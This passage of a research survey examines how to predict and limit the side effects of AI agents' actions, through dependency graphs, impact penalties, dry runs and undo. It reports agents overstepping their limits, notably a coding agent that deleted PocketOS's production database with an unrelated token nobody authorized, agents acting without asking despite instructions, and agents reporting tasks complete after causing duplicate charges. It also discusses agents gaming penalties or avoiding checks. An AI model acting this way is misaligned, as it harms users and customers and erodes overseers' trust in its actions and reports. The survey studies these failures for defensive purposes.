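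Keller and colleagues also question how reliable the inputs are, because people are poor at estimating likelihoods. The engine model has 254 direct links, so the experts had to supply 508 numbers. The results are also hard to compute. The researchers estimate that the engine has about 8.5 × 10^19 possible paths, or 1.9 million if no path has more than six steps. The recommended limits for Cambridge Advanced Modeller are three or four steps per path and fewer than 50 components per model. Many software systems would have to be described very coarsely to fit within these limits.

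Simple properties of the graph can replace some of this work. Keller and colleagues tried three: the length of the shortest path between two components, the number of links that must be cut to separate them, and the number of neighbors they share. Together these explained 58 percent of the variation in the engine's combined likelihoods. For the helicopter, no single property explained more than 11 percent, because most of its direct likelihoods were very small and a few were very large. The researchers tested these shortcuts only against the method's own output, not against real changes.

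The method's main weakness for an impact penalty is that it describes an average change. *Change prediction using interface data* (2013) lists three limitations: the inputs are subjective, engineers can't adapt the model to a specific change, and the data go out of date as the design changes. Brahma and Wynn similarly note that probabilistic methods of this kind can't predict the outcome of a specific change. The method would give the same estimate for two ways of renaming a column, so an agent couldn't use it to choose between them.

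It also defines impact as redesign work rather than harm. A payroll failure that an engineer can fix by editing one line has a small impact, even if nobody gets paid that week. A penalty could keep the formula and replace redesign work with harm, but someone would then have to estimate the harm. Hidden channels also remain a problem. Oduncuoglu and Thomson write that the method can't systematically identify kinds of change that nobody anticipated.

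### Effects on later maintenance

For a coding agent, the auxiliary goals in attainable utility preservation could be later tasks in the same project. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how agents' changes affected the agents' ability to complete such tasks.

The researchers assembled 100 sequences of three tasks from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the three tasks in order, starting each one from the code it had left after the previous one. The same agent also attempted the second and third tasks starting from code in which the project's developers had completed the earlier ones. The difference between the two attempts shows how the agent's earlier work affected its ability to do the next task. The researchers ran five coding systems with two language models each, which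 produced 1,996 paired attempts, and judged the results with tests that the agents couldn't see.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Paired attempts | New task solved, compared with developers' code | New task solved and earlier tests pass: developers' code, agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | −5.6 points | 33.6%, 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 points | 23.7%, 1.9% |
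| Passes all earlier tests, new task not already done | 619 | −1.1 points | 54.3%, 57.0% |

In all ten combinations of system and model, agents solved fewer new tasks when they built on their own work. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because on the first task, where both attempts started from identical code, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction. The last column partly reflects how the researchers defined success, since an agent that inherits a failing test has to fix it without being told about it. The effect on new tasks alone is a better measure of lost ability.

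Almost all of this loss occurred when the agent's earlier work had left tests failing. When all earlier tests passed, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers'. The 2.7-point advantage in the last row could be due to chance.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether six properties of an agent's earlier change predicted its effect on the next task, using only the 619 cases in the last row. One property was the number of parts that depended on the changed code, compared with the same number for the developers' change. It had no clear association with whether the agent's earlier work helped, whether it hindered, or how much text the agent processed. This is only weak evidence against using the count as a measure of lost ability, because just 36 cases involved hindrance. The results are compatible with each standard deviation of additional dependents doing anything from reducing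 the odds of hindrance by a third to increasing them more than fivefold. The researchers also did not test whether changes with more dependents were more likely to break the earlier tests, although such failures accounted for most of the loss.

The location of a change was more clearly associated with later success. The odds that the agent's earlier change helped with the next task were 2.2 times as high for each additional standard deviation of overlap between the functions it had touched and those the next task required changing. A penalty on every change in ability, such as the one in attainable utility preservation, would also penalize this benefit.

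A smaller change can do more harm than a larger one, as happened when an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3. The developer had defined replacements for two outdated names once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the places that the task required. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. But later code in the project relied on the developer's definitions of the old names, so 8 of 10 tests for the third task failed with the agent's version. A penalty on the number of affected parts would probably have favored the agent's narrower edit.

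Pan and colleagues also used a different baseline, comparing the agent's work with that of competent developers, whereas most impact penalties compare it with doing nothing. In 28 percent of the cases with failing earlier tests, the agent had produced no valid change for the preceding task. Compared with a competent developer, an agent that does nothing can therefore make later work harder.

A designer could adapt the experiment by using past tasks from a project as auxiliary goals and testing whether a proposed change makes those tasks harder. This would take a lot of compute, since every proposal would require many agent runs. Running the project's existing tests takes far less, and in this study their results showed where most of the loss would occur.

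### A trigger for checks

An impact set is more useful for deciding what to check than for setting a penalty. In the 20-part example, suppose the loss is 0.02 for each check, 0.05 for each repair, and 0.25 for each part left broken, as in the earlier migration example.

| Strategy | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 20 × 0.25 | 5.00 |
| Check the 25 listed parts and repair the broken ones | 25 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.25 | 3.50 |

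The same list that made a poor penalty reduces the total cost by 30 percent when the agent uses it as a list of parts to check. The 15 false alarms add only 0.30 to the total, and the 10 missed parts are no worse off than if the agent had checked nothing. With these costs, checking the list is worthwhile if its precision is above 10 percent.

The penalty can then count only the failures that a test has confirmed, each multiplied by its weight. Service D still works, so it would add nothing to the penalty. A careful agent that updated every program would no longer receive a larger penalty than a careless one.

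The agent could still avoid the penalty through hidden channels, so the company should also check some parts that aren't on the list. For example, the list might leave out 475 of a system's 500 parts, including 10 that the change will break. A random sample of 50 of the omitted parts would contain one of those 10 on average, and none about a third of the time. One sample is therefore weak evidence about a single change, but samples from many changes would show how much damage the lists usually miss. Sampling would also make it riskier for an agent to favor actions with short lists.

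Some effects may need a person's judgment instead of an automatic check, as Lindner and colleagues suggest for high penalties. A company could require approval whenever payroll appears on the list, however many other parts are on it. Wide ranges, such as the 0 to 1 that Walker and colleagues' tool gives for files with no history, could also trigger a request for approval. But if a tool misses payroll half the time, the agent can't treat the lack of a request as permission to go ahead.

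The agent may still learn to avoid triggering checks if they slow it down and so reduce its reward. The designer can weaken that incentive by having separate software run the checks and not counting the time they take when calculating the agent's reward.

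## Actions that dependency graphs do not represent

A dependency graph of a company's software contains services, functions and tables, so an analysis based on it can find damage only to these. But agents also delete files, send email, spend money and change access permissions, and these actions affect people, backups and budgets that the graph doesn't include.

It helps to sort the gaps by what the model is missing, because different gaps need different repairs.

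- A node is missing if the graph leaves out something the action affects, such as a customer or a backup.
- An edge is missing if the graph contains two things but not the link between them, such as a credential that two programs share. Hidden channels between software components are gaps of this kind.
- A rule for change over time is missing if the effect depends on delays, retries or load.
- A value is missing if the model can predict an effect but not whether the user authorized it.

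One action can involve all four gaps, as in these invented cases:

| Action | Missing node | Missing edge | Missing rule for change over time | Missing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a table of old orders | An auditor who will need it next year | A second table that copies from it | The copy goes blank at the next nightly refresh | Whether "clean up" meant "delete" |
| Send an email | The person who reads it | The address forwards to an outside mailing list | A retry sends the message again | Which of two drafts the user meant |
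| Buy a flight | The colleague who has to travel | The flight and the hotel share one budget | A delayed payment goes through after a second attempt | Whether a nonrefundable fare is acceptable |
| Revoke an access token | A contractor who relies on it | A backup job that uses the same token | The job fails only when its current session expires | Whether the user wanted to lock the contractor out |

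A dependency graph can include every dependency without showing when a service will be overloaded. If a database can answer 100 queries a second, five agents can each send it 19 a second without a problem, but a sixth doing the same would overload it. The graph has the same kind of edge for all six agents.

Two actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together when the graph is missing an edge between them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent with 1,500 euros to spend on a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they are 100 euros over budget. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is nonrefundable, so the user has paid 900 euros and has no trip.

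Granting access is harder to represent than revoking it because granting it breaks nothing, so the blast set is empty. But someone can now do things they couldn't do before, and any damage comes later, from whoever uses the access.

### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one that customers depend on. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

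The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of disk storage) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. This required an API token, which works like a password for programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's system deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation.

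The volume also held its own backups, so they were deleted too. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, although the payment system was still billing them.

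Crane wrote his first statement before Railway recovered the data, so accounts based only on that statement overstate the loss. In *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, Leib (2026) reports for ABC News that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday and said it took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive found out. The ABC report wrongly describes Cursor as Railway's code editor.

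Abdelwahab gives Railway's version in the blog post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The recovered data came from offsite copies that Railway keeps for disasters. Crane says that every Railway token gave full access, while Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but that the process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked whether production used the same volume. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but an agent could have corrected a guess like this one by checking a record of which environments used the volume.

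### Which record would have predicted the loss

A graph of PocketOS's code would have been little help. It might have shown that the application used a database, but not which volume held the database or what else was on that volume. The relevant facts were spread over several other places:

| Fact | What was missing | Where someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The production database was on this volume | Edge | The hosting account's settings |
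| The token could delete volumes | Edge | The token's scope at Railway |
| Deleting the volume would delete its backups | Edge | Railway's documentation |
| A deletion through the API took effect at once | Rule for change over time | Railway's API documentation |
| Rental companies needed the data on Saturday morning | Node | The bookings in the database |
| Nobody had asked for a deletion | Value | The user's request |

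An inventory linking volumes to the services and backups that depended on them would have predicted most of the loss. The link between the volume and its backups was the hardest to guess, but Railway stated in its documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", and a customer had already asked on its forum how to prevent this (tlonny, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*).

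Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer had deleted the wrong volume through the same API (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). Railway's support staff replied publicly that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through its dashboard.

But an agent using the inventory would also have predicted that the loss was permanent, unless the inventory included Railway's offsite copies. Crane evidently didn't know that those copies could restore his data. Even without a complete inventory, the agent could have avoided the mistake by stopping to ask, since no one had asked it to delete anything.

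### What the user authorized

*Task Success Is Not Enough* introduces SABENCH, a benchmark of email, calendar and ticket tasks. Agents made unauthorized changes in 15.2 percent of runs, and the rate depended heavily on the kind of trap in the task.

| Trap | Example | Runs with an unauthorized change |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, when two emails match | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Reply to a customer about an outage that also has an internal ticket | 11.0% |
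| Wrong target | Reply to the latest request, when a similar email has come from someone else | 7.8% |
| Cascade | Move a meeting that includes outside partners, without sending them new invitations | 6.5% |

In the ambiguous tasks, any change the agent made before asking a question counted as unauthorized, even if the agent guessed correctly. The models were instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous, but they acted without asking in 192 of 495 runs (38.8 percent).

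A perfect dependency graph could show who would receive either of Alice's emails and what would happen next, but not which email she meant. Two users with identical inboxes could make the same request and mean different messages. In these cases, the agent needs to know what the user meant, which it can learn from an earlier conversation or by asking.

A graph may not be enough to identify the overreach cases either. In one task, a client has complained by email that a service keeps timing out, and the user asks the agent to reply. An internal ticket describes the same complaint. Four of the 11 models replied correctly and then added a comment to the ticket. The email and the ticket were related, but that didn't mean the user wanted a comment.

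More links may even lead agents to make more mistakes. In ambiguous tasks, agents acted without asking 76.1 percent of the time when the item was part of an email thread, a recurring series or a similar structure, compared with 10.6 percent when it was not. These were different tasks, however, so something other than the links could explain the difference.

Some results depend on how strictly one defines authorization. If only changes visible to outsiders count, the overall rate falls from 15.2 to 7.6 percent, although ambiguous tasks still have a much higher rate than the others. Three people judged a sample of 106 changes and reached a majority verdict on 78, which matched the benchmark in 72 cases. A designer who wants to separate intended from unintended effects will face many cases in which reasonable people disagree or aren't sure.

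### When an action happens twice

An agent often can't tell whether an action has worked. Suppose it charges a customer and gets no reply:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The agent sends the charge |
| 30 seconds | The agent stops waiting for a reply |
| 35 seconds | The agent checks the list of charges and finds nothing |
| 40 seconds | The agent sends the charge again, and it goes through |
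| 90 seconds | The first charge goes through |

If an agent repeats a payment request that was late but had not failed, the customer pays twice, even if the agent checked the dependency graph before retrying. A graph that links the billing service to the customer's card would be the same whether the first request had failed or was only late.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on six simulated services. The tasks included billing customers, sending announcements and deploying software, and the instructions told the agent to do everything exactly once. Li introduced faults on purpose and counted duplicate effects in 25,930 episodes. These are the rates for the strongest models:

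| What happened to the first request | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It succeeded, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models did well when checking could reveal the answer. In the other two cases it couldn't, and strong models did about as badly as weaker ones. Li caused the faults deliberately, so the percentages don't show how often agents cause duplicates in everyday use. The agents also rarely noticed the problem, and in 90 percent of the episodes with a duplicate, they reported completing the task.

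Li proves that checking alone can't guarantee that an agent finishes its task without causing a duplicate if there is no known limit on how late a request can arrive. An agent that always finishes the task must at some point resend a lost request. If the first request is only late and arrives after that point, the agent has seen exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost, so it resends and causes a duplicate.

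Waiting longer helps but is slow. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule that waited up to an hour before resending got 84 percent of episodes right and took 50 minutes on average. A better solution is an idempotency key, a label the agent attaches to a request. If two requests have the same key, the service carries out only one. When every service that needed keys accepted them, the duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the second.

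Knowing whether a service accepts these keys would let an impact estimate include the risk of a duplicate, but agents often can't get this information in a standard form. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to tools. According to *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?* (2026), MCP's reports of failed calls have no standard field that shows whether repeating the call is safe.

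### The ramification problem

A designer might try to close these gaps by listing every effect of each action. Deleting a volume removes the database and backups stored on it, including the bookings, so rental companies can't identify their customers. Closing the hosting account or deleting the project would have the same effects, and the designer would have to list them again for each action. If 20 actions can remove a volume and 30 facts change as a result, the list has 600 entries.

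In logic-based AI, the ramification problem is the difficulty of specifying the indirect effects of actions. There are too many to list for each action, partly because they depend on the situation. For example, deleting a storage volume destroys backups only if the volume contains them.

The usual approach is to list only the direct effects and derive the others from general rules. In the example, 20 statements specify which actions remove a volume and 30 rules cover the consequences, which makes 50 in total instead of 600. One rule might be that removing a volume also removes any backup it contains.

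The rules must also specify which facts cause which. Suppose a website is up exactly when its web server and its database are both running. The web server is running but the database is not, so the site is down. An agent then starts the database. The facts now contradict the rule, and consistency could be restored if either the site came up or the web server stopped. A program that looks only for the smallest change could predict either outcome, because each changes one fact. To predict that the site comes up, it needs a causal rule that running the web server and the database together brings up the site.

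Dependency reachability is a rough solution to the ramification problem, because it derives an action's indirect effects from links that the graph records only once. But it usually ignores the conditions under which an effect passes along a link, and it can't derive effects on anything missing from the graph, such as a person waiting to pick up a rental car.

### Declared effects

Planning programs have long described an action by its preconditions, which must hold before it, and its effects, which hold afterward. Babu and Iyer (2026), in *Contract2Tool*, trace the idea to STRIPS, a planning system from 1971. A description of the PocketOS deletion might look like this:

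```
delete_volume(v)
  preconditions: v exists
                 the token allows deletion
  effects:       v no longer exists
```

MCP offers much less detail. A tool's developer can add up to four yes-or-no hints: whether the tool only reads, whether it is destructive, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether it interacts with the outside world. In a census of 98,291 tools, Trofimov and Novikov found at least one hint on 74 percent. But one publisher had supplied 45 percent of the tools, and excluding them lowered the share to 53 percent. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026), 59 percent of 2,766 tools had no hints.

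Even when hints are present, models may not use them. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) added hints to the descriptions of 128 functions and ran eight models on 800 conversations. The hints didn't measurably change accuracy. Three models made destructive calls that the task didn't require less often, and five made them more often. The researchers didn't tell the models to use the hints, and an explicit instruction might have helped.

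Training can also help. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) reports that small models learned to ask for confirmation before destructive actions, but that this behavior carried over only partly to tools they had not seen before.

It may be safer to have software enforce the declarations. *SPECMEM* (2026) simulates a system that saves time by guessing an agent's next tool call and running it early. The system does not run a call early if the tool is declared to have an irreversible effect. In each stream of 400 calls, it ran about 214 safe calls early and delayed about 41 others that it had guessed correctly. No wrong guess did harm, but this follows from the rule itself, and a wrong guess could still do harm if a tool's declaration were inaccurate.

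Declarations can supply missing edges between a tool and the things its developer knows it changes directly. They can also supply part of the missing rule about retries. But a "destructive" hint on Railway's deletion tool wouldn't have shown the agent that the backups were on the same volume.

### Effects learned from before and after

Running a tool and comparing the system's state before and after can also show what the tool does. Kovalenko and Redchych did this for the same 128 functions, which belong to simulated services, running each function from many starting states. If no successful call changed anything, they classified the function as a read. If a call did change something, they repeated it to see whether the second call changed anything further. They found 79 reads and 49 writes, and 16 of the writes had a further effect when repeated.

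The comparison was not enough to determine which writes were destructive. Sending an email only adds one message to a mailbox, but the researchers classify it as destructive because the sender can't undo it once the recipient has read the message. Two people and two language models labeled the 49 writes, and all four agreed on 38. They disagreed, for example, about whether overwriting a file counts as deleting data and whether filing a ticket counts as contacting someone.

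Babu and Iyer used a language model to infer the preconditions and effects of 100 invented tools from each tool's documentation and records of the state before and after calls. The best version reached an F1 of 0.98 on effects. It got the whole description exactly right for 77 percent of the tools, but many of its errors were harmless. Agents that used the learned descriptions to choose tools completed 98.0 percent of tasks, compared with 99.0 percent using correct descriptions and 77.5 percent when they chose among all 100 tools without this help.

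The records helped because documentation can leave out details that the next step needs. For example, the models inferred from the documentation that a calendar search returns a list of events, but the next tool needed the identifier of one event. In a separate test, descriptions learned from documentation alone identified the correct next tool 84.1 percent of the time, while the best descriptions that also used the records did so every time.

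These results probably overstate how well the method would work on real tools. The tools were simulated, most of the records came from successful tasks, and the researchers had fixed the list of possible effects in advance. A model that learns from the state before and after each action can find missing edges, but only between things someone has decided to record. If the list had no entry for "the backup still exists", for example, the model couldn't have learned that a tool deletes backups.

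### Dry runs

A dry run shows an agent what an action would do without carrying it out. For the trip, the agent could first request prices, which changes nothing. It would see that the total is 1,600 euros (900 plus 700) and look for a cheaper hotel before booking anything. Trofimov and Novikov also suggest temporary holds, which reserve a seat or room for a limited time. But the tool has to offer such a feature, and MCP's hints don't show whether it does.

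There is little direct evidence of how much dry runs reduce side effects. *StateMirror* (2026) comes fairly close, but it looks for hallucinated tool calls, not side effects. It checks a coding agent's calls before they execute and flagged errors in 79 of 475 runs. The agent proposed a different call in 78 of those 79 runs after being warned of the error. A valid call can still delete the wrong data, so the study doesn't show how many harmful actions such a check would prevent.

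SABENCH tested two simpler policies on 115 tasks. The preview policy required the agent to list its intended changes before making them. The confirmation policy required it to ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user hadn't named.

| Model | Unauthorized changes: no policy, preview, confirmation | Goal achieved: no policy, preview, confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3%, 13.0%, 5.2% | 95.7%, 91.3%, 79.1% |
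| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2%, 20.0%, 12.2% | 93.9%, 87.0%, 80.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3%, 13.0%, 7.0% | 97.4%, 95.7%, 84.3% |

Confirmation clearly helped all three models, while the preview's benefit was statistically significant only for Qwen. This was a weak test of previews, because the agent wrote the list itself and nobody read it. Confirmation may cause fewer failed tasks than these results suggest, since nobody answered the agent's questions and some of the failed tasks might have succeeded after a reply.

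Kovalenko and Redchych also tested agents with a scripted user who answered their questions. Claude Haiku 5.5's average accuracy rose from 49.1 to 53.5 percent, but models that rarely asked questions gained nothing. Even Haiku mostly asked for missing details rather than permission, and only 3.8 percent of its destructive calls followed a "yes" from the user.

A dry run can reveal edges missing from the dependency graph and some effects over time, if the tool's developer has built them into the preview. A dry run alone can't establish whether the effects are acceptable, but the agent learns that they are if the user sees the preview and approves it.

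### Undo

Undo is useful because it also works for effects that nobody predicted. After the PocketOS incident, Railway changed its API so that deleted volumes and their backups can be recovered for 48 hours. An agent could still delete the wrong volume, but someone could restore it within that time.

Recovery within the 48 hours depends on a person noticing the deletion in time. If an agent deletes a rarely used archive on a Friday evening, the 48 hours may run out before anyone returns on Monday. The protection also covers only certain kinds of deletion. In the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a Railway customer had deleted data with a command inside the database, which left the volume in place. The customer asked for the same kind of recovery as PocketOS. Railway replied that the two cases were very different because its safeguard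 covered the deletion of a volume.

Some actions cannot be fully reversed. A refund returns the money from a duplicate charge, but the customer may have missed a rent payment in the meantime. Li therefore counts a double charge as a duplicate even if it is refunded. Undoing an action can also cause harm if the agent is wrong about what happened. For example, the company loses money if the agent refunds a payment that never went through.

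Trofimov and Novikov used a list of eight ways that outside effects can go wrong to assess six systems that manage agents' actions. Several of the systems can hold back an action until the rest of the task has succeeded, or reverse it if the task fails. None covered all eight problems, and none could control how outsiders respond.

### How people respond

Suppose an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it. By then the supplier may have turned down another customer or bought materials in response, and withdrawing the offer doesn't reverse either action. Trofimov and Novikov use a similar case to show the limits of undo.

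If an agent emails a supplier that is missing from the dependency graph, adding the supplier as a node would still leave its response uncertain. The same email might prompt one supplier to start work and another to ask a question. A dry run can show the text and the recipient, but not the reply. A company can hold the email until a person approves it, which prevents a premature response. That doesn't help in a negotiation, where the agent has to make an offer to learn how the other side will react.

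People's past responses could provide rough probabilities of how they will respond, much as past failures can for software. But the studies of declared effects, learned effects and confirmation used simulated tools or scripted users, so they provide almost no evidence of how well anyone can predict what people will do.

### Long sequences of actions

Small errors can add up over a long task. If a model of the system has a 98 percent chance of remaining correct after each action, its chance of still being correct after 50 actions is 0.98^50, or about 36 percent. Checking the system's actual state during the task would correct some errors, but only after the actions that caused them.

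Later actions may also depend on facts that the agent was supposed to establish earlier. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents establish such facts before acting, using 656 cases in areas such as customer service and healthcare. In one type of task, the agent had to check the correct charge to confirm that it was a duplicate, then refund it and notify the customer. They tested five models in two setups each and counted a run as successful only if the agent had the necessary evidence before every action.

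| Task | Success across the ten setups |
|---|---|
| Judge whether a proposed action should go ahead | 78–98% |
| Investigate and correctly do nothing | 34–73% |
| Investigate and take one action | 31–61% |
| Carry out two or more actions in a fixed order | 12–65% |
| Carry out two or more actions in any order the dependencies allow | 34–66% |

The models were much better at judging a proposed action than at gathering the evidence for an action themselves. The results don't show a steady decline in performance as the number of actions grows, because many failures occurred before the first action, when agents acted too soon or stopped investigating too early. They also don't show how well agents would do on tasks with hundreds of actions.

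Longer tasks also give actions more opportunities to interfere with each other. Fifty actions form 1,225 pairs. Listing each action's effects separately can miss problems that arise from a combination, such as a flight and a hotel that together exceed a shared budget. Running the whole sequence on a copy of the system could reveal many of these problems. But the copy would not include people's reactions, such as a supplier reading the agent's third message and changing plans before the agent sends the fortieth.
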